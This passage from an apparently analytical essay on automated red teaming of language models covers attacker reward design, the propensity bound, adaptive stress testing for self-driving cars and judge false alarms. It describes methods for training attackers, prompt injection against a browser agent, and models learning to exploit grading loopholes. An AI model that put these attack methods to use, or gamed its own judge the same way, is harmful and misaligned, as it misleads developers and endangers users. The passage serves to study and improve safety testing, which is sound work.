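Samvelyan and colleagues name their fixed categories as a limitation of the method. Microsoft's red team writes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that safety benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, while a model with new abilities may cause harms nobody has defined. For example, the team began looking for new kinds of misuse when models became more persuasive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommended open-ended red teaming to NVIDIA,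 where Padmakumar and colleagues work. It gave the company's framework 10 percent for its use of red-teaming findings, because the framework considered only risks specified in advance.

A known list can also lose its value as a test. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations practise red teaming, developers who know the categories in advance often strengthen the system against them. Red-teamers who use those categories then find less. A low attack success rate on the list would give a false impression of how the system handles everything else.

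The easiest response is to make the list of goals longer. A language model can write thousands of goals, and Padmakumar and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker can pursue a new goal without retraining, although less successfully than a familiar one. But a person or a model still has to come up with each goal, and a language model also produces some ideas more often than others, so the original problem recurs in the choice of goals.

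Another approach is to derive goals from what the target can do. In OpenAI's GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues turn existing training tasks into red-teaming exercises, each with a goal suited to the tools available. If the target can delete files, the goal may be to make it delete a directory. If it handles private data, the goal may be to make it send the data elsewhere. Each task that developers add to train a new ability therefore also adds a place to look for failures. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios from a public competition, where the goals and settings differed from those in its training. The approach is more useful for finding harmful actions, which a list of tools can suggest, than for finding harmful advice, which any model that can write can give.

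The categories could also come from the attacks. *PIPETTE* describes a program that breaks successful attacks down into a small set of reusable components, which nobody has to list beforehand. The program adds to the reward when the components already found can't explain a new success. The motivation was that assigned tasks had failed to keep tactics varied. One earlier attacker succeeded 68.75 percent of the time in training and another only 33.39 percent, yet the target trained on the more successful attacker's output was easier to break afterwards. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for the other target. However, the learned components describe tactics. The attacker still receives its harmful task from outside, so the method doesn't extend the list of failure classes.

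An assignment can produce variety without having any content. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports training a language model with instructions that told it only the number of the role it was playing. The model answered each prompt in six roles, and an answer earned a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five if its quality passed a threshold based on the original model's answers. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained one gave 40. Although the experiments did not include red teaming, one role might in principle specialise in insults and another in leaks without anyone listing those categories. But the roles would differ in whatever way the distance measured, and with an ordinary sentence encoder the result might be six ways of asking for the same thing.

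An attacker that chooses its own goals instead of working from a list is still limited by its judge, which detects only certain kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues' attacker had no assigned goals, but it found cybersecurity failures only with a broader classifier. A written list at least lets other people see what is missing. Someone still has to read the target's replies to find failures that neither the list nor the judge covers.

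## The claim that dense rewards reach rarer failures

An assigned goal gives the attacker a direction, but it doesn't help much if the failure almost never happens. If one attack in a million gets the target to reveal a phone number, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n$$

If one try in a million succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 100,000 tries is 9.5 percent. An attacker with a pass/fail reward would probably get only zeros, which give no basis for favoring one attack over another in training. Each of Tava's attackers wrote 36,864 attacks in training, which would give a 3.6 percent chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3 million tries.

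When successes are this rare, few of GRPO's groups carry any learning signal.

| Success rate | Chance of a success in 100,000 tries | Groups of 16 with a learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 0.016% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.0016% |

Failures this rare can still matter. If a model answers a billion messages a day and fails on one in a million, it fails a thousand times a day.

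A graded score can supply the missing signal, so the attacker can improve before any attack succeeds. Suppose 15 replies in a group are flat refusals that score 0.01, and one is a more hesitant refusal that scores 0.04. Because GRPO rescales rewards within the group, the attack behind the hesitant refusal gets an advantage of about +3.9, the same as a lone success would get under a pass/fail reward.

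Dense rewards help an attacker reach rarer failures only if attacks that come closer to the failure also score higher. A target may become impatient, then rude, then insulting, and its toxicity score would rise at each stage. But a reply either contains a phone number or doesn't, and a judge may give zero to every reply without one. The same scale would then be dense for insults and sparse for leaks, so partial credit would mainly help the attacker find failures with visible near misses.

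### Turning a small probability into a reward

Testers can base partial credit on the target model's probabilities instead of relying on the judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so testers who can read those probabilities can work out how likely a harmful reply is without waiting for the target to write one.

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), the nonprofit research lab Transluce used this idea to build a reward it calls the propensity bound. According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the reward is a lower bound on how often, and how much, a model's replies meet a written criterion.

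To see how it works, take one attack and let $p(y)$ be the target's probability of answering it with the reply $y$. Testers want the total probability $P$ of all the replies that count as failures, but they can't list them all. Instead they use a helper model that produces the failure readily, such as a version of the target steered toward it. Call the helper's probabilities $q(y)$, and assume for now that everything it writes is a failure. Then

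$$\log P\;\ge\;\log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big]$$

The first step holds because the helper writes $y$ with probability $q(y)$, so each reply contributes $q(y)\times p(y)/q(y)=p(y)$ to the average. The average is therefore the target's total probability for the failures the helper can write, which is at most $P$. The second step follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

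The program samples replies from the helper, looks up their probabilities under both models and averages the differences. If one attack makes the target fail once in a million replies and another once in ten thousand, a hundred ordinary samples of each would almost certainly show no failures. The bound can be as high as −13.8 for the first attack and −9.2 for the second, so the attacker can earn a clearly higher reward for the second.

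In practice some of the helper's replies won't be failures, or will be mild ones. The graded version of the reward therefore includes the judge's score $s(y)$, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\lambda\,s(y)+\log p(y)-\log q(y)\big]$$

The same two steps show that this is a lower bound on $\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda s(y)}]$, which grows when the target writes high-scoring replies more often. The reward also depends on the judge's preferences again. With $\lambda=10$, a reply that scores 0.96 instead of 0.83 earns 1.3 more, the same gain it would get if the target were 3.7 times as likely to write it.

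### How the helper favours some routes

The gap between the simple bound and $\log P$ equals the KL divergence of the helper's replies from the target's own failing replies, so the bound is exact only if the helper fails in the same ways as the target, in the same proportions. Nobody knows those proportions for a failure that hasn't been seen yet.

For example, a target might phrase a piece of dangerous advice as a blunt instruction or as sympathetic encouragement. Attack A mostly produces the blunt version, and attack B mostly produces the sympathetic one. The table compares the bound for three helpers, assuming each helper words its replies just as the target would.

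| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of blunt advice | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Chance of sympathetic advice | 1 in a billion | 1 in a thousand |
| True value, $\log P$ | −13.8 | −6.9 |
| Bound, helper writes only blunt advice | −13.8 | −20.7 |
| Bound, helper writes both equally often | −16.6 | −13.1 |
| Bound, helper writes only sympathetic advice | −20.7 | −6.9 |

Attack B is about a thousand times as likely to succeed as attack A. But if the helper writes only blunt advice, the attacker gets a higher reward for attack A. The bound is correct in every row because it never exceeds the true value, but it can still rank the attacks in the wrong order, and the attacker learns from that ranking.

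A reader commenting on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* raises a similar problem with a method for estimating how often a model fails. The method mixes the model with a second one that misbehaves more often. If the second model tends to use one particular insult, mixing in more of it makes that insult more common, but not another insult the original model might have used, so the estimate misses the other insult.

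Testers could use several helpers that misbehave in different ways, or train the helper along with the attacker, but neither approach would help with a route that no helper ever takes.

### What the propensity bound has found

Transluce trained attackers with this reward to write realistic prompts for several open-weight models, including Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The attackers found previously unknown behaviour, including cases where models encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. But Transluce had told the attackers which behaviours to look for, so these results are better evidence that the reward helps attackers find new ways to trigger a known kind of failure than that it helps them find new kinds.

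A year later, the same lab published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a much larger catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. The patterns range from harmless oddities, such as answering an English question in Russian, to dangerous advice. The researchers grouped similar prompts and then sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in about 1 percent of replies and others consistently.

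If a prompt causes a failure in 1 percent of replies, about 300 samples give a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Such prompts are rare, but a pass/fail reward could work once the attacker begins writing the right kind. The propensity bound is more useful earlier, when the attacker must choose between prompts whose failure rates are all too low to measure.

The catalogue doesn't show how much the reward contributed to the range of failures in it, because Chowdhury and colleagues did not compare rewards. They used one search that had access to the model's internals and gradually changed prompts to bring out a behaviour, and another that generated and tested prompts in bulk.

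### Finding crashes in a simulator

Engineers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem because crashes are rare, but they can detect collisions exactly in a simulator, without a judge. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program controls the car's surroundings and tries to cause a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. The aim is to find the most likely crash according to a probability model of the surroundings, because engineers care more about plausible accidents than freak ones.

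A simple version of the reward has two parts. At each time step, the program earns $\log p(a_t)$, where $a_t$ is its choice of what the pedestrian and the sensor noise do next and $p(a_t)$ is the probability of that choice in the model. Unlikely events therefore cost more, much as a KL penalty makes unnatural attacks costly. When the simulation ends, the program receives

$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the car hit the pedestrian}\\ -\alpha-\beta d & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

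where $d$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance gives partial credit, since a near miss loses less than a wide one.

Whether partial credit leads to a crash depends on $\alpha$, the fixed penalty for a miss. The table gives the total reward for four invented simulations under two settings.

| Simulation | Sum of log-probabilities | Distance | Total, $\alpha=100$, $\beta=10$ | Total, $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ |
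|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops normally | −5 | 4 m | −145 | −9 |
| Near miss | −12 | 0.5 m | −117 | −12.5 |
| Crash caused by sensor noise | −20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Crash caused by a pedestrian's sudden leap | −30 | 0 | −30 | −30 |

With the large penalty, the program gets more reward for a near miss than for a normal stop, and more for any crash than for a near miss. Without the penalty, it gets the most reward when the car stops normally.

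With the large penalty, the distance term also has no effect on the ranking of crashes, because it applies only to misses. A red-teaming reward could use the same design. If a classifier score above 0.5 counts as a failure, the reward could be the score divided by 0.5, capped at 1. Replies scoring 0.1 and 0.4 would earn 0.2 and 0.8, while replies scoring 0.83 and 0.96 would both earn 1. The attacker would get partial credit for failed attacks but no extra reward for successes with higher classifier confidence. However, a leaked phone number that scores 0.05 would still earn only 0.1.

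### The same crash again

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing as a tractable way to find failures without simplifying the scenario. But an exact check for collisions doesn't guarantee useful or varied results. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso and colleagues point out that with the original reward, the search often found crashes that no car could have avoided and tended to find the same type of crash repeatedly.

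The repetition follows from the goal of finding the most likely crash. In the table, the crash caused by sensor noise earns 10 more reward than the leap, so a program that maximises reward would report only the sensor-noise crash, even though engineers would want to know about both if the car could have prevented them. No judge is involved, so judge bias can't be the cause. This supports the view that maximisation itself narrows the search, at least when successes earn different rewards.

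Unavoidable crashes are a different problem. Engineers want to find the car's mistakes, and a collision is easy to verify but only a proxy for a mistake. If a pedestrian leaps out right in front of the car, the car may have done nothing wrong.

Corso and colleagues added domain knowledge to the reward in two ways. One uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving, to steer the search toward crashes in which the car behaved improperly beforehand. The other rewards scenarios for being dissimilar to those already found. With these additions, the search found more relevant failures than it had with the original reward. The dissimilarity term is meant to change the search's goal, as are the novelty bonuses for red-teaming attackers.

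The distance term requires some domain knowledge too. A designer who measures the distance to the pedestrian gives no credit for getting closer to a parked lorry. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the distance term. Their program stores the situations it has reached, returns to them and explores from there. It found crashes at a pedestrian crossing in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods failed without the term.

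A search can reach a rare failure without partial credit if it saves promising intermediate states and returns to them. A red-teaming attacker could do something similar in a long conversation by returning to the fifth turn and trying a different sixth turn. An attacker that sends only one prompt has no intermediate replies from the target to return to.

### Graded and pass/fail rewards on language models

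Comparisons on language models give mixed results. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) found that a graded reward did slightly better than a pass/fail reward against two small models and worse against two others, but better in every test where a safety filter also protected the target. In *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026), removing a judge's graded score from the reward lowered success on unfamiliar tasks from 67.0 to 58.5 percent. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that the propensity bound raised success on unfamiliar goals from 7.0 to 60.0 percent against one target but only from 56.4 to 62.8 percent against another. The bound almost always failed when the attacker trained on a single difficult goal.

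A graded signal seems to help most where success is rare, as we would expect if a pass/fail attacker learns nothing from groups with no successes. If that attacker already succeeds in half its attempts, most groups contain both successes and failures, and a graded score adds less. The graded score still steers the attacker toward some failures over others, and these may not be the ones the testers want. The single-goal failures are harder to explain by rarity alone. Perhaps an attacker with several goals can learn from the easier ones first and then apply the same skills to the harder ones.

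These comparisons measure success, and a graded reward could raise success while reducing coverage. For example, a target might have ten failure classes, four of them common enough for a pass/fail attacker to find. An attacker trained with a graded reward might reach two of the rare ones. If one of those two earns the highest scores, this attacker may end training with a higher success rate but produce only that class, while the pass/fail attacker still produces four.

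In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce prompts that were both successful and varied for each assigned behaviour, partly with an objective that favours new strategies in each round. The models elicited every behaviour in a subset of a harmful-behaviour benchmark, and false statements 85 percent of the time. The study is about variety in the ways to elicit a given behaviour, and its main comparison isn't between graded and pass/fail rewards.

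### Giving the attacker more information

A designer can also give the attacker more feedback without changing its reward. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to test the agent in the company's web browser. In a prompt injection, someone places malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An attack may succeed only after the agent has taken tens or even hundreds of steps, so success signals are sparse and late.

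Before submitting an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker reads the record, revises the draft and tries again. The agent might ignore the malicious text in one draft, but begin the harmful task and then stop when given another. A pass/fail reward would give both drafts zero, but the attacker can see from the records that the second came closer.

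Unlike a bonus for near misses, this feedback can't make a near miss more rewarding than a success. It can still affect which failures the attacker finds first, because some kinds of failure leave clearer signs of progress in the record than others.

In GPT-Red, the feedback may also include the probabilities of the target's tokens and comments from judges. Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attacks after seeing the results than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. Reward shaping can't explain that gain, since the attacker wasn't learning from rewards.

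For prompt injections, GPT-Red's reward depends on whether a valid attack achieves its goal. For harmful advice, the reward is based on a graded rubric that measures how close the target's reply is to a maximally harmful answer. Wallace and colleagues added filters for this task because the attacker could otherwise earn reward in unhelpful ways, such as supplying the harmful content itself and asking the target just to reword it.

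### When one strong attack is enough

Some testers may not need a variety of attacks, because a criminal who wants a browser agent to forward private documents needs only one that works. On this view, testers should look for the strongest attack, and collecting varied, weaker ones distracts from that. OpenAI's training for Atlas partly reflects this view. The company trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed.

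Whether the view is right depends partly on who causes the failure. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the target fails on the input $x$, and $u(x)$ the share of ordinary use that consists of $x$. The two kinds of risk are

$$\text{deliberate: }\max_x f(x)\qquad\qquad\text{accidental: }\sum_x u(x)\,f(x)$$

The maximum matters because an adversary can choose $x$. The failures that ordinary users encounter add up over many different inputs, not just the worst one.

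Suppose eleven kinds of ordinary question can lead a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice. One causes two failures in every million conversations, and each of the others causes one. In a billion conversations, the chatbot gives dangerous advice 12,000 times. A tester who finds and fixes only the worst kind prevents 2,000 of these failures. The self-harm replies Transluce found to ordinary-seeming messages pose this kind of risk, so testers need to find a wide range of the messages that trigger them.

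Even for deliberate attacks, finding the strongest one is enough for only some purposes. One reliable attack shows that a browser agent isn't ready for release. But if the attacker finds nothing, testers can conclude that the agent is safe only if the search was broad. An attacker that only tries role-play, for example, may fail against an agent that would have obeyed a false claim of authority.

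Fixing the strongest attack also doesn't necessarily make the agent much safer. If three unrelated tactics succeed 90, 85 and 80 percent of the time, blocking the first lowers an adversary's best chance only from 90 to 85 percent. But if all three exploit the same weakness, one example could be enough to find it, and repairing it may block all three. Testers need to try other attacks after the repair to tell which case they are in.

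Another problem is that the strongest attack against one target may be weak against another, as with Lee and colleagues' plain reinforcement-learning attacker. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed targets, the attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others. In their preliminary runs, an attacker trained against a single target often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Adding many targets with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness.

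Developers may not need the strongest attacks for defensive training. Wallace and colleagues measured how often GPT-Red's attacks succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of these and other held-out attacks, and as many as 89 percent in the best case. However, both halves came from the same attacker, so the stronger attacks may have used tactics that also appeared in the weaker ones.

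## Whether attackers find faults in the target or in the judge

Finding a rare failure is only useful if the failure is real. In most language-model experiments so far, a classifier or another language model judged whether the target had failed, and often the same model supplied the reward. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own work, an attacker could get credit for finding a weakness in the judge instead of the target.

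A judge can have a blind spot, so that real failures earn little or nothing. It can also raise false alarms, so that harmless replies earn a reward. Suppose an attack makes the target fail with probability $f$, and the judge flags a failing reply with probability $d$ and a harmless one with probability $a$. Under a pass/fail reward, the attack earns on average

$$f\,d+(1-f)\,a$$

An attack that always gets the target to leak a phone number earns 0.05 on average if the judge detects one leak in twenty. A harmless question earns 0.9 on average if the judge wrongly flags nine out of ten answers to it, so the attacker learns to ask the question. Testers can discover these false alarms by reading the list of findings, but failures the judge misses don't appear there.

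### A judge with a wider scope

With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity failures of a kind that Zhao and colleagues' earlier toxicity classifier did not detect. The curiosity attacker and the plain reinforcement-learning attacker missed these failures even with Llama Guard 2.

The judge's scope therefore mattered, since no attacker found this failure class when the judge did not check for it. The objective mattered too, because two attackers that already had high-scoring attacks never searched for cybersecurity failures, even though they could have earned reward for them.

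It is less clear that the target failed. The GPT-2 target was limited to 20 tokens per reply, and the cybersecurity replies in the paper contain almost nothing an intruder could use. Llama Guard 2 still scored them at 99 percent. Unlike the earlier classifier, it scores the attack and the reply together, so a request about breaking into a computer may raise the score whatever the target answers. Using the broader judge changed what the attacker looked for, but false alarms may be part of the reason.

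### Polite corrections scored as toxic

Hong and colleagues reported that their curiosity attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, even though the model had given no toxic replies in an official test with the same classifier.

In 13 of the 14 different examples the paper prints, the target politely explains that a question makes no sense or rests on a mistake. The classifier gave the four examples in the main text toxicity scores of 94, 88, 85 and 51 percent, and those in the appendix between 67 and 99 percent. Some of the explanations are wrong, such as one denying that dogs and cats can live in the same house, but that error isn't toxic. The target's instructions had also told it to explain itself when a question made no sense, so in most of these examples the attacker had got the target to follow its instructions.

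The 196 is therefore a count of flagged prompts, not of toxic replies. We also can't conclude that 13 in 14 of the flagged replies were harmless, because Hong and colleagues selected the examples and don't say how. We would expect them to pick convincing ones, and they printed plainly offensive replies from another target, so they probably weren't avoiding offensive text here. But the other 182 could still include real failures.

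Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to provoke the same model for five minutes each. None of their 100 attempts scored above 0.5, which the researchers took as a sign of automated red teaming's strength. But the people were trying to get toxic replies and had little reason to ask innocent questions about cats. The sample is also too small to show that they were less successful than the automated attacker. If the attacker made 40,000 attempts, as in the experiments whose setup this one copied, its 196 successes are a rate of about 0.5 percent. People who succeeded at that rate would have a 61 percent chance of no successes in 100 attempts.

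They tested the Dolly target with a different classifier and compared its verdicts with GPT-4's on several thousand replies. They report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94 and conclude that the two judges largely agree. Those figures fit the "not toxic" verdicts, with precision and recall swapped. In the paper's table of verdicts, the classifier flagged 44.5 percent of the replies as toxic, and both judges called 23.6 percent toxic. GPT-4 therefore confirmed only about 53 percent of the flagged replies, even though its instructions counted anything that might make someone uncomfortable as toxic.

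### When real failures are rare

A judge with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the target fails in 0.1 percent of 100,000 replies, and the judge detects 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless replies. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged replies, or 8.3 percent, are real failures.

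The same judge does much better against a worse target.

| Target's true failure rate | Share of replies flagged | Flagged replies that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

As developers make targets safer, the share of real failures in the list falls. The measured success rate also stops being informative. In the last two rows, the target becomes ten times safer, but the share of flagged replies barely changes.

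These figures are for unoptimised attacks. Whether training makes the problem worse depends on whether the same prompts repeatedly trigger false alarms. Suppose 0.1 percent of an untrained attacker's prompts always make the target fail. If the judge's false alarms are pure noise, every harmless prompt earns 0.01 on average, while a prompt that causes a real failure earns 0.9. Training with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ would then raise the share of real failures among flagged replies from 8.3 percent to more than 99 percent, according to the formula for the best attacker.

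Now suppose that 1 percent of the harmless prompts get a reply that the judge always wrongly flags as a failure. Each of those prompts earns a reward of 1, slightly more than a real failure earns. The best attacker's success rate rises to about 99 percent, and the share of real failures among its flagged replies falls to about 3 percent.

In practice, false alarms probably tend to repeat. A classifier gives the same text the same score, and in Hong and colleagues' examples it makes the same mistake about several polite corrections. *ATTCK-R* (2026) also warns that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread similar ones, and that a wrong verdict partway through can redirect the attacker.

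### Which error the attacker finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which of a judge's errors a model would learn to exploit. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Judges of this kind sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct.

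For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the model produced it before reinforcement learning and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in a training step to get what they call exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step. For example, a pattern that makes up 4 percent of answers and that the judge accepts 30 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that makes up 0.3 percent of answers and that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The model will therefore be rewarded for the more common pattern about four times as often, even though the judge accepts the rarer one at three times the rate.

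In the 12 runs of the main experiments where the model began exploiting a pattern, the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. On hard problems, models exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one run.

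This may help explain the Llama 2 examples. Even without training, a small GPT-2 attacker writes muddled questions. The target would have corrected it often, so the classifier had many corrections it could mislabel.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had solved about one time in six before training. It never occurred on easy ones, which the model solved about three times in four. GRPO's scaling offers an explanation. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer has an advantage of

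$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This value is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20 percent of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64 percent, so a false alarm affects the model's training more when other rewards are scarce. The same should hold for an attacker facing a very safe target, where a false alarm may be the only reward in its group.

Lyu and colleagues had to make the patterns common by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three control runs without the added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers also used no KL penalty. Their experiments are good evidence about which error a model finds first, but not about how often models exploit such errors in ordinary training or in red teaming.

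### A classifier the attacker had not met

Zhao and colleagues argue that maximising a harm score encourages an attacker to exploit the classifier's quirks, and that a threshold reduces this incentive. To test this, they rescored the attacks from training with a second classifier that was not used in the reward. The plain reinforcement-learning attacker's success rate fell sharply. Among attackers with similar success rates on the first classifier, DiveR-CT had the highest success rate on the second. The drop was smaller for attackers with lower success rates in training.

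This is what one would expect if plain reinforcement learning had been exploiting the first classifier, but the paper is inconsistent about what the second one was. The main text names a Danish model, while the appendix names an English hate-speech classifier. According to Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, a model of this kind detects whether Danish text is offensive. The replies in this experiment were in English, so if the researchers used the Danish model, its results are hard to interpret. Even if they used the English one, a disagreement between two classifiers doesn't show which was wrong.

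All six of the plain attacker's listed successes against the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 are refusals. The classifier scored them as 64 to 83 percent toxic, so the attacker was rewarded even though the target had behaved well. Several of the refusals repeat or mention the objectionable subject while declining to discuss it.

DiveR-CT's listed successes against these two targets don't look much better. They include jokes and sarcastic remarks that few people would call harmful, with scores as high as 99 percent. A threshold can't exclude a harmless joke that scores 94 percent. The threshold may even help the attacker find more varied false alarms, since it leaves more room for novelty, and a diversity score would count that as an improvement. These are selected examples too, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was.

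### How often people agree with the judge

Someone has to read the replies to find out which verdicts are wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest such check among the recent studies discussed here, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, kept the replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people rate them from 1 to 5. They counted a reply as harmful if it was rated 3 or more, meaning it at least partially complied with the harmful request.

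By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22 percent of the flags were right. (The text swaps the two percentages, but it also says that the number of replies falls as the ratings rise, which fits the counts.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. One judge was right 51 percent of the time and another 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

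The judges would probably do much better across all of a target's replies than that result suggests, because the sample contained only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. It left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But attackers earn their reward from flagged replies, so the harder sample is the relevant one for red teaming.

The study also followed several attacks during optimisation. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. One method tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps what a judge flags, which gives it many chances to collect a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed.

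Other checks found fewer errors. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language-model judge with human labels on 500 replies from models that accept spoken input, some of them under optimised attack. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies (1.6 percent) and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7 percent). Of all the replies it flagged, 81 percent were unsafe, but that share is high partly because more than a third of the sample was unsafe. If the same error rates held for a target that fails once in a thousand replies, only 0.7 percent of the flagged replies would be real failures. The researchers attribute the errors to surface cues about the topic, which also seem to have caused the errors on the Llama refusals.

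People can't always tell whether the target or the judge is at fault. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 replies and resolved their disagreements, but 108 replies were still labelled as ambiguous or partial compliance. On the remaining 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 78 percent of the time and Llama Guard 77 percent. The researchers chose many replies on which automatic judges had disagreed, so these figures understate the judges' usual accuracy.

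### What the remedies leave open

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the target fails in one of every thousand replies, and two judges each detect 90 percent of failures and raise false alarms on 1 percent of harmless replies. If the judges' errors are independent, 89 percent of the replies that both flag are real failures. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 14 percent are real failures.

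Current judges seem to share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were nearly unanimous about some behaviours and still consistently wrong. One judge was right only 17 percent of the time when the other three had all misjudged a reply. Hong and colleagues took high correlations between their classifier and two others as evidence that the attacker wasn't exploiting their classifier, but shared errors would produce high correlations too. Requiring two judges to agree also enlarges the blind spots, because the attacker no longer gets a reward for a failure that either judge misses.

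A narrow criterion removes many false alarms. If the judge has to decide whether a reply reveals a private address, it shouldn't count a polite correction about cats as a failure. But it will also miss every other kind of failure. The criterion also has to control the reward. In Beutel and colleagues' safety experiment it did not, and a general moderation score outweighed the assigned goals. A narrow test can also be a poor one. In Padmakumar and colleagues' single-goal runs, the malware detector accepted any code as malware.

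Testers could instead restrict themselves to behaviours that judges assess well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selects 41 such behaviours, on which the judges' average accuracy reaches 70 percent. This restriction makes comparisons between attacks more reliable, but it leaves out failures that are hard to recognise. An attacker trained on the selection would not be rewarded for finding them.

Some failures need no judge, because a program can check whether an agent deleted a directory or sent a file to the wrong address, but no program can check directly whether medical advice would hurt someone. An exact check can also measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but useless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning attacker that raised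 a computed score without providing meaningful evidence about the defence under test.

Human audits are better at finding a judge's false alarms than the failures it misses. In the earlier example with 100,000 replies, a person reading the flagged ones would find about one real failure in every 12, and the rest would be false alarms. The judge's 10 missed failures are scattered among 98,911 unflagged replies, so a person would have to read nearly 10,000 replies to find each one. For this reason, the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged replies, so they can't show how many failures the judge missed. Testers could reduce the work by grouping similar replies and reading a few from each group, though a rare failure might not form its own group.

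One audit may not be enough, because an attacker can move on to another error. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a model had exploited and repeated the run, the model began exploiting a different one, only 10 or 20 training steps later than it had begun exploiting the first. More general repairs work better but don't eliminate the problem. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that a hardened mathematics judge wrongly accepted an average of 42 answers per training run, down from 655.

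Before training starts, testers can check for the most likely exploit by running the untrained attacker, reading the replies that the judge flags, and looking for a harmless kind that keeps recurring. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples, about 5 percent of the answers in one training run, to estimate how often their model produced each pattern, but they already knew which patterns to look for. In several runs, a pattern that the model initially produced less often later replaced the first exploit because the judge accepted it more often, so testers would have to keep reading replies during training.

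## Whether diversity scores count distinct failures

Even with a perfect judge, testers would still have to work out how many distinct failures 500 successful attacks exposed. Most red-teaming papers instead report the average distance between attacks, which can be higher for the attacker that found fewer distinct failures, even if the encoder measures every distance correctly.

### Two groups that outscore ten

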